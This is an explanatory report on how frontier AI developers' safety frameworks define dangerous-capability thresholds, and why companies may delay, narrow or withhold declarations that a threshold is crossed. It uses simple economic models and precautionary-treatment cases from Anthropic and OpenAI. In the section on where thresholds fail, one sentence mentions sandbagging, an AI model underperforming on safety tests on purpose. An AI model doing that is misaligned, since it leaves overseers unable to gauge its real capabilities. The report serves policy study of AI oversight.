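# Designation avoidance: why AI developers may delay, narrow or withhold declarations of dangerous capability

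## What a dangerous-capability designation is and what it triggers

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each has a safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous abilities the company watches for and sets out what it will do when a model acquires them. These abilities include helping someone build a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer systems. For each ability, the framework defines a capability threshold, the level at which the developer must put stronger safeguards in place, such as filters against misuse, monitoring, tighter security around the model and sometimes a pause in training. A designation is the official declaration that a model, or the developer's progress as a whole, has reached a threshold.

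The developer makes that declaration and must also meet the obligations it triggers. Designation avoidance means delaying, narrowing or withholding the declaration because of those obligations. Where this can happen depends on each company's framework, and the frameworks differ considerably.

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted something similar by early 2026, and that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The frameworks remain company policy, and the companies can and do rewrite them. In May 2026 OpenAI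 introduced a separate document for its legal duties, but described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

The public learns about test results and designations mainly from system cards (also called model cards), which developers publish with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company must discuss whether it believes it has crossed any of its thresholds, and must cover its released models and some that it uses only internally.

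### What the thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. The concern in each is severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds. A model with High capability significantly increases existing dangers. In biology, that means giving a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model with Critical capability creates an unprecedented route to severe harm. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention,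 or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Whether a model meets a threshold depends heavily on how people interpret words such as "meaningful" and "many", which no test score can settle.

Google DeepMind follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), whose main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. To set them, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimum set of capabilities a model would need for each. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and machine learning research. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe.

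Anthropic has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons, and the higher one if it can stand in for the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems with so much access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. The fourth covers automated research, and Anthropic considers it met under either of two conditions. The first is that its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that the company sees or expects AI capabilities advancing at twice the earlier rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

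Anthropic can reach this threshold before any one of its models does, because pace of progress is a property of a company, not of a model. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two Anthropic statements from November 2026 and points out that both can be true. In a securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. In a system card dated 9 November, it stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

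### From test results to a decision

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide that the model has reached the capability level, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve trials with human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. OpenAI describes the determination as a holistic judgement on all the available evidence, including evidence about how robust the tests are, so a high score alone does not decide it. When OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026, its *Path to Astra*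 (2026) cited both benchmark scores and expert-led assessments against a hardened browser and operating system.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can make decisions without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership, receives information about the process and can call for reports. The board may reverse a decision where necessary.

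Anthropic's in-house experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it. They have final say over whether the assessment is adequate and what the company does with its models as a result. They report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the board. The board and the Trust need to approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

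Google DeepMind runs what it calls early warning evaluations, with "alert thresholds" set slightly below its Critical Capability Levels so that a model does not pass a level unnoticed between rounds of testing. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the level and draws up a response plan, which usually centres on safeguards. If Google judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the level, the plan may instead include moving the alert threshold. When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, staff write a safety case, which is an assessable argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says that safety cases are reviewed before external launches and, at the advanced levels for machine learning research, also before large-scale internal use.

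Google's framework assigns the decision to accept the safety case to "the appropriate governance function" and names no committee or officer. Its section on governance mentions only legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. OpenAI and Anthropic are more open about who decides, but none of the three companies gives a regulator or an outside evaluator a vote on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

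### What each level requires

Anthropic's duties changed most in 2026. Its earlier policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a series of increasingly strict safeguard standards. Once a model crossed a capability threshold, the company had to meet the next standard up. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which followed this earlier design, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. This commitment was somewhat weaker than it sounded because, as Williams and Freund note, a footnote would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards.

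In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the ladder with two lists. The first sets out what the company plans to do at each threshold, regardless of what its rivals do. The second contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for protections already in place, and it still commits to delay under certain conditions. If it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A similar commitment applies if all the competitors at that level can make such an argument themselves.

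| Developer | Level | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Security controls during development. Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release. |
| OpenAI | Critical | Safeguards during development too, whatever the release plans. A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | AI Safety Levels | The next safeguard standard in place, or a pause in development and release. |
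| Anthropic, now | Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or better; for novel weapons, protections over a wider range of uses. |
| Anthropic, now | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | An account in Risk Reports of capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk. |
| Anthropic, now | Automated research | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, alignment assessments, stronger internal attack testing, externally reviewed Risk Reports. |
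| Google | Tracked Capability Level | An assessment of the remaining risk, which the company must find acceptable before release. |
| Google | Critical Capability Level | The same assessment with a safety case, and a recommended level of security for the model's weights. |

The weights in the last row are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them has the model and can remove its safeguards. Google recommends stronger security at higher levels, but it may accept weaker security if, for instance, others apply the same to similar models. Of the levels now in force, only OpenAI's Critical requires a halt to development regardless of what competitors do, and the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's High level carries much lighter duties, which vary by area. For AI self-improvement, High requires only security controls.

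### A finding and an act

An assertion is a statement that a speaker puts forward as true, and it can be false or insincere. A declaration is an utterance by which someone with the right authority makes something so, such as a verdict or an appointment. When a judge pronounces a defendant guilty, the judge asserts that the defendant committed the crime and also changes the defendant's legal position, because the court can now pass sentence. A journalist who writes that the defendant did it makes the same assertion but has no authority to convict.

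Like a verdict, a designation both states a finding and creates obligations. When OpenAI designated Astra, it told the public something about what the model could do and triggered its own Critical duties. If an outside laboratory had published the same test results, readers would have learned as much about the model, but OpenAI's framework would have required nothing new until OpenAI made its own determination. A mistaken designation would still oblige the developer to add safeguards, just as a mistaken verdict binds until a higher court overturns it.

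The wording of the frameworks supports this, though unevenly. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable "if we conclude that it crosses the threshold" for automated research, so the duty depends on the company's conclusion. Google also attaches an effect to the negative finding. If the company assesses that a model has reached no level, the model counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release. OpenAI ties its duties to models that "cross" a threshold. In practice, somebody still has to determine that a model has crossed it, although the wording sounds like a matter of fact.

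The comparison with a court is imperfect, partly because some safeguards come before a formal determination. OpenAI undertakes to start work on them when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and it did so with Astra. In August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. More importantly, a developer, unlike a judge, has a stake in the outcome because it bears the burden of every duty it declares to be in force.

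### Where a threshold can fail to take effect

A model can have a dangerous ability and still trigger no new duties if its developer doesn't know about the ability and so has nothing to declare. The tests may be too weak to show it. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better tools and techniques for drawing out its abilities. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques of this kind, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. A model might also perform below its real ability in a safety test, which researchers call sandbagging.

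In other cases the results point towards the threshold, but the people who weigh them find them inconclusive. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. Outsiders may read such evidence differently. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to the company's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Such a disagreement is not evidence of bad faith on either side.

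A developer may also have the evidence for a designation and not declare one. This is designation avoidance if the developer holds back because of the duties a designation would bring. Outsiders will find it hard to tell this apart from honest doubt. The same few people judge the evidence and make the declaration, and the frameworks give them wide discretion. An executive who would rather not declare can ask for one more study without denying any test result, which delays the declaration for as long as the study lasts. OpenAI's framework sets no deadline for a deep dive.

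Avoidance can take five forms, and a developer might do any of these things for good reasons too:

- Delay: the developer has sufficient evidence but puts off the declaration while it goes on training or using the model.
- Precautionary treatment: the developer applies the threshold's safeguards while saying that it has not established that the model crossed the threshold.
- Redefinition: the developer rewrites the threshold so that a model which met the old wording does not meet the new one, or keeps the threshold and lightens the duties.
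- A dropped category: the developer removes a whole kind of risk from its framework, so that there is no longer a threshold for a model to reach.
- A missing document: the developer releases a model without the system card or report in which a designation would have appeared.

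## When declaring costs the developer more than staying silent

A developer has a motive to avoid a designation that would leave it worse off than staying silent. Anthropic has acknowledged that its earlier policy created such a motive. As Williams and Freund summarise the company's reasoning, the higher thresholds carried such burdensome duties that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached them.

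Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's scaling policy, describes this pressure in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Crossing them would have required the company to protect its models against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic. As staff tried to prepare, the company's risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressure". Karnofsky was defending a decision to lighten those duties, so he had a reason to stress how badly they worked. His account is still rare first-hand evidence that the pressure existed, though it doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic withheld a designation.

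### A simple model of the decision

The model below uses hypothetical numbers for illustration. A developer must declare or stay silent. It puts the probability that its AI model has crossed the threshold at p. Declaring costs the developer C and brings it a private benefit B, whether or not the AI model has crossed. Silence costs nothing if the AI model has not crossed. If it has, there is a chance q that someone exposes the silence, which brings a penalty F. There is also a chance h of a harm that the safeguards would have prevented, and H is the part of that harm the developer bears.

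Declaring therefore costs C − B, and silence costs p(qF + hH) on average. A developer that follows its own interest declares when

p > (C − B) / (qF + hH).

Society bears the whole harm, S, and wants a declaration when

p > C / (hS).

The second formula omits the fine because a fine only moves money from one party to another. It also omits the private benefit, on the assumption that the developer mostly gains it at its rivals' expense. Counting all of C as a loss to society favors the developer by overstating that loss, since rivals will pick up some of the revenue it loses.

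Declaring a dangerous capability can lead a developer to add safeguards, restrict access and slow its work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes safeguards against misuse as often burdensome, because they restrict beneficial uses or slow development and release. According to Karnofsky, filtering weapons-related requests required Anthropic to change production systems, keep the filters cheap and up to date, handle complaints about harmless requests that were blocked, rule on exemption requests, and get partners that host the models to run the same filters. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of its concerns about the model. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that these concerns also led OpenAI to reserve the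 model's full cyber abilities for a limited group of testers.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four drawbacks of disclosure for a developer: competitors may learn its commercial secrets, its reputation may suffer, its legal exposure may grow, and rivals that report nothing avoid these problems.

For example, let C = 100, B = 20, F = 1, H = 2,000 and S = 100,000, all in millions of dollars, with q = 0.2 and h = 0.01. Declaring costs the developer $80 million. Even if the developer is certain that the model has crossed the threshold, silence costs it $0.2 million in expected fines and $20 million in expected harm. Its cut-off is 80 / 20.2, or about 4. Since no probability can exceed 1, this developer never declares, however strong the evidence. Society's cut-off is 100 / 1,000, or 0.1, so a declaration would be better for society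 whenever the developer thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the model has crossed.

### What moves the cut-off

Each row of the table makes one change to the example.

| Change | Developer's cut-off | Society's cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| No fine (F = 0) | 4.00 | 0.10 |
| Certain exposure (q = 1) | 3.81 | 0.10 |
| Fine of $300 million | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Fine of $3.9 billion | 0.10 | 0.10 |
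| Developer bears $8 billion of the harm | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Developer bears all of the harm | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Harm four times as likely (h = 0.04) | 1.00 | 0.025 |
| Declaring costs $40 million | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Declaring brings in $80 million | 0.99 | 0.10 |

A fine of $1 million, about the size of the fines in the first US state laws on frontier AI, lowers the developer's cut-off from 4.00 to 3.96. Better detection barely helps when the fine is that small. The effect depends on the fine multiplied by the chance of exposure, so a $60 million fine with certain exposure has the same effect as a $300 million fine with a one in five chance.

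Most of the gap between the developer and society comes from H, because the developer in the example bears only 2% of the harm. If it bore all of the harm, it would declare slightly more readily than society wants, because it also gets the private benefit. Courts could not easily make it bear all of the harm, since a company cannot pay out more than it is worth.

The stricter the duties at a threshold, the stronger the developer's reason not to declare that it has reached it. Writers of safety frameworks could reduce that reason by weakening the safeguards, but weaker safeguards would prevent less harm. Making the safeguards less burdensome without weakening them avoids this problem. Karnofsky wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", and warns that people who find a safeguard unreasonable may follow its letter but ignore its spirit.

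The developer also has some control over p, because it decides how thoroughly to test. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models evaluators who estimate a system's danger from the most dangerous ability that any test detects, so the estimate never exceeds the truth. If the tests have a constant sensitivity r and the system is a distance d past the threshold, the chance that they have detected the crossing is 1 − e^(−rd). This is 63% when r and d are both 1, and 39% when r is halved. A developer that underfunds its tests can therefore keep p low without concealing any results. Penalties that apply only to known dangers may encourage this, and Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

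The model assumes that the developer cares only about money, but some executives and staff will care far more about a catastrophe itself than about their company's share of the damages. For them, H is much larger than any court award. The model also treats adding safeguards and declaring the capability as a single choice, although a developer can add safeguards without declaring anything.

### Why a developer that means to declare may still wait

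So far the choice has been between declaring now and never declaring. In practice there is a third option, which is to declare later.

A developer that would bear $10 billion of the harm has more at stake, and its cut-off is 0.8 if q and h are the chances over one year. If it puts p at 0.9, it prefers declaring today, at a net cost of $80 million, to staying silent for a year, at an expected cost of about $90 million. But it may do better by waiting three months if its safeguards will be ready then and declaring will cost $60 million instead of $100 million because less work has to stop. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, three months of silence cost about $22.5 million. Declaring then costs another $40 million after subtracting the private benefit, for a total of about $62.5 million, which is $17.5 million less than declaring today.

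For society, the same three months carry an expected harm of $225 million, against a saving of $40 million.

The assumption that C falls with time fits the frameworks reasonably well. At OpenAI's Critical level, a declaration stops all further development if the company has not yet specified its safeguards, but may stop very little if it has. When the three months are up, the developer faces a similar choice, and it may wait again if another training run or product launch is due by then. Through a series of short delays, it can stay silent for a long time without anyone having decided that it should.

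Waiting can also be sensible. Another round of tests may show that the model has not crossed the threshold, in which case declaring earlier would have incurred C for nothing. But the tests may never settle the matter. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its model helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky reports, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. A developer that waits for certainty could easily add safeguards well after they were needed.

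### What a rival's launch changes

Part of C comes from delay. If the safeguards take four months and each month off the market costs $25 million, the total is $100 million. If a rival then launches a comparable model, customers can switch, and each month of delay costs $50 million. C doubles to $200 million. For the developer that bears $10 billion of the harm, the cut-off rises from 0.8 to 1.8, so a company that would have declared at p = 0.9 no longer does. The cost to society hardly changes if the rival serves those customers equally well.

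The rival's model may also reduce h, because safeguards on this model prevent less harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, October 2025) found that the safety frameworks of at least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, referred to this kind of comparison explicitly or implicitly. The comparison has some logic, but the developer has to know that the rival's model is equally capable and less well protected, which is hard to establish from outside. Some risks, such as harmful advice to users, also grow with the number of people exposed, whatever the rival does. And many small increases in risk that each look acceptable can add up. A developer under commercial pressure has an incentive to judge all of these points in its own favour.

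*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the general idea that competition can override caution. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, when the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

The experimental evidence is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round, a Safe choice moved a player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately, but added to their risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that players facing a higher maximum risk would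 be more careful, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

In exploratory analyses, players were substantially more likely to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. If developers behave like these players, a rival's launch may affect them more than a larger penalty would. But the players were choosing how to develop a technology and never had to decide whether to disclose a danger.

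### What a developer gains by declaring

A developer that declares a model dangerous also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders fix the vulnerabilities. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". The announcement was not a designation, since Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, but OpenAI's designation of Astra attracted similar attention, including a report whose headline could be read as praise for the model, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

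B includes only the part of this publicity that the declaration adds, since a developer can advertise a model's abilities by publishing test scores without declaring anything. That part may still be considerable, because customers have more reason to believe a company's claims about its product when the company has restricted the product to back them up.

A reputation for candour also has value. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies known for safety may earn a "trust premium" with customers, partners and potential staff, gain more influence over future regulation, and suffer less reputational damage if something goes wrong. It is unclear how much investors would pay for this. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% of whom agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially. Only 14% rated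 their own ability to assess risk as good, so many may struggle to tell which companies deserve the premium. The survey also covered responsible practices in general, not declarations of dangerous capability.

A developer that declares a dangerous capability and then adds the required safeguards can show a court or regulator that it followed its published policy. But the declaration is also proof that the developer knew about the danger, which could hurt it legally if the safeguards fail. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which are rules that protect companies from liability for what they report. They thought that without such protection, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks.

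When B is larger than C, the incentive reverses. If declaring in the original example cost $15 million and brought in $20 million, the developer's cut-off would fall below zero, so it would declare even if it were sure that the model had not crossed the threshold. Society would want a declaration only if the probability that the model had crossed it were above 0.015. Over-declaration is most likely where the duties are light, or where the developer already has the safeguards or was planning a restricted release. OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement, which requires only security controls, could meet these conditions. Its Critical level is much less likely to lead to over-declaration, because the publicity would have to be worth more than the work OpenAI would have to halt.

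Declaring dangerous capabilities too readily also does harm, because unnecessary safeguards get in the way of legitimate users and people may stop listening to warnings. Karnofsky fears that if a company slowed down alone, without a compelling case that the risks were high, it would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

### A formal model of safety warnings

No survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to directly test what makes AI developers disclose or withhold evidence of dangerous capabilities. In Ding's formal model, a laboratory has verifiable evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning lets defenders reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. It also gives a rival reason to think the laboratory may have made progress, and the rival may then speed up its own research.

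An advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose if a rival speeds up, so it withholds warnings more often than a less advanced one. The rival knows this and treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress than it otherwise would. If the rival sped up after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. Over a wide range of conditions, the rival therefore speeds up after only some warnings.

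In Ding's worked example, a laboratory gains 4 units from issuing a warning, but preparing it uses between 0 and 12 units, depending on the case. If the rival speeds up in response, which happens after 61% of warnings, an advanced laboratory loses 3 units and a less advanced one loses 1. Among laboratories with evidence of danger, 18% of the advanced ones issue a warning, compared with 28% of the less advanced ones. If preparation uses 3 units, only the less advanced of two laboratories with identical evidence issues a warning.

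These percentages come from numbers chosen for illustration and are not estimates of how often real companies stay silent. Unlike a designation, the warning in the model creates no duties for the laboratory. The model does add a component to C, and that component is largest for the developers with the most valuable leads.

It also shows how rewards for warnings can make accidents more likely. If the laboratory's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings always make accidents less likely, because it would not otherwise accept the disadvantage of issuing them. Publicity or subsidies can lead it to issue warnings even when they raise the risk. When an outside reward raises the benefit of warning from 4 units to 7, a third of the advanced laboratories and half of the others publish, but the rival now speeds up every time. Warnings reduce the probability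 of an accident by 0.024 percentage points when the benefit is 4 units, but increase it by 0.077 points when the benefit is 7.

Letting laboratories warn defenders in confidence works much better in the example. Ding resets the benefit of a public warning to 4 units and adds a private channel that reaches fewer defenders. The share of advanced laboratories that report their evidence, publicly or privately, rises from 18% to 31%. The rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk grows to 0.159 percentage points.

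## Applying safeguards without declaring the threshold crossed

In the previous section's model, adding safeguards and declaring a capability were a single choice. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly used precautionary treatment, which means adding safeguards without declaring the capability.

A new model may do so well on tests that its developer can no longer show it is below a capability threshold. The developer can then apply the safeguards for that threshold and release the model without officially deciding whether the model has crossed it. The developer may keep testing afterwards, but may never announce a result.

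A developer can leave open whether a model has crossed the threshold because the tests measure this only indirectly. A test can show that a model answers virology questions better than most virologists, but the threshold concerns whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help, which is much harder to prove or disprove.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 protections and called this a "precautionary and provisional" step. The relevant threshold was the forerunner of today's lower weapons threshold and also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it "could not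 rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard".

After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to protect its next most advanced model in this way, even if it had not yet determined that the protections were necessary. It wanted them ready before they were required, and it wanted to start improving them early. The company added that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 had not passed the threshold, but it set no date for reaching a conclusion.

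The word "precautionary" suggests that Anthropic did more than its policy required, which is doubtful. Under the version then in force, Anthropic could use the lower standard, ASL-2, only for models "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Any model it could not place that far below needed ASL-3, so the protections were arguably compulsory even though the finding was provisional.

### High capability in biology

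In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High capability in biology (Fortune, 2025). On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its users, and treated it as High. OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could give novices the kind of help that defines High, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

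OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High. Each later improvement might look minor, but several together could take a model across the threshold. A developer that compares each model only with the one before could miss this.

The test results left room for doubt. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that required extensive literature searches, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought the agent had substantial potential to help people such as graduate students with laboratory experience. But they thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and that some of the agent's mistakes could set back even semi-experienced people by months.

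In August 2025 OpenAI used almost the same wording about GPT-5.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

In November 2025, OpenAI found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, did not reach High in cybersecurity, but the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) forecast that models would cross the threshold "in the near future". Eleven weeks later, in February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says, "We do not have definitive evidence that this model reaches our High threshold". OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out that it was capable enough.

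The company relied on three tests: solving professional-level hacking puzzles, finding and exploiting real flaws in web applications, and carrying out complete attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three. It solved 12 of the 15 network scenarios, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, solved 8.

OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary for High but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks lack defenders who might disrupt an attack. There was also evidence against a High rating, since the model solved none of a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios run by Irregular, a security company.

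### Whether the findings became final

Neither company seems to have published a final finding on Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5.3-Codex. Both used the provisional wording again for later models. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.5 under ASL-3, and in July 2026 it wrote of Claude Opus 5 that "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities". CB-1 is the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

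In April 2026 OpenAI was "continuing to treat" its new model, GPT-5.5, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. It extended this treatment to its Instant series for the first time in May (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026) and to all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, in July (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

OpenAI's language on cybersecurity then became firmer. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI described its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". It presented no new evidence about those models, and was mainly contrasting them with Astra, for which it could not rule out Critical. The wording may have been a loose summary rather than a new finding.

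OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is inconsistent about biology. Its results summary states that OpenAI determined that Astra "reaches" High, but the detailed discussion concludes that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and adds that laboratory studies may change this conclusion. Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests, but two of those three may have become too easy to be informative.

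### The case for acting before the finding

The main argument for precautionary treatment is that it protects people while the evidence is still incomplete. Fortune (2025) quoted a member of OpenAI's staff who was not sure that ChatGPT Agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, lists OpenAI's decision to classify the model as High without definitive evidence among the practices other developers should copy.

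Using safeguards early also gives a developer practice. Anthropic reported in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that ASL-3 had proved feasible and that having to comply with it had led the company to build more accurate filters.

In the previous section's hypothetical example, one developer would bear $10 billion of a $100 billion harm. If its model has crossed the threshold and lacks safeguards, the harm has a 1% chance of happening, so the expected cost is $100 million to the developer and $1 billion to society. The developer declares only if it puts the probability that the model has crossed above 0.8. Suppose it can now apply safeguards without declaring, at a cost of $60 million, and that these prevent 90% of the expected harm. The remaining $40 million of the cost of declaring comes from duties that only a declaration triggers. The developer now adds safeguards whenever the probability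 is above about 0.67. At a probability of 0.7, when it would otherwise have done nothing, this reduces the expected cost to society from $700 million to $130 million, including the cost of the safeguards.

However, this developer no longer declares, because even if it is certain that the model has crossed the threshold, precautionary treatment costs it about $70 million and declaring costs $80 million. At a probability of 0.9, where it would previously have declared, the expected cost to society rises from $100 million to $150 million. Society still gains more in the first situation than it loses in the second, but only because the developer can supply 90% of the protection without declaring. In real cases, the value of the practice depends on how many of the duties take effect.

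### Which duties took effect

The table relies on the companies' own accounts, and "in full" means that the developer judged the duty met.

| Case | In full | In part | Not applied, or not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Safeguards against misuse for biological weapons | Real-time filters for the other weapons the threshold covers; some security controls | No duty clearly left out |
| ChatGPT Agent, biology | Safeguards against misuse | None evident | Whether security met the High standard |
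| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity | Safeguards against misuse by customers | Monitoring of use inside OpenAI | Full safeguards for use inside OpenAI; whether security met the High standard |

In the Claude Opus 4 case, Anthropic listed measures for every criterion in its ASL-3 standards, and no duty appears to have waited for a final finding. The case therefore gives little support to a possible objection to precautionary treatment, that some duties depend on the official label and may never start if the developer only adds safeguards.

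Some of the measures were incomplete, for reasons unrelated to the label. The real-time filters on prompts and answers covered only biological weapons at first. Anthropic called its limits on data leaving its secure systems "preliminary" and was still reducing exceptions to its security controls. It had expected to need 5–10% of its employees on security and reported 5.2%, including people in "security-adjacent roles". It was also meeting a security standard that it had revised shortly before the launch.

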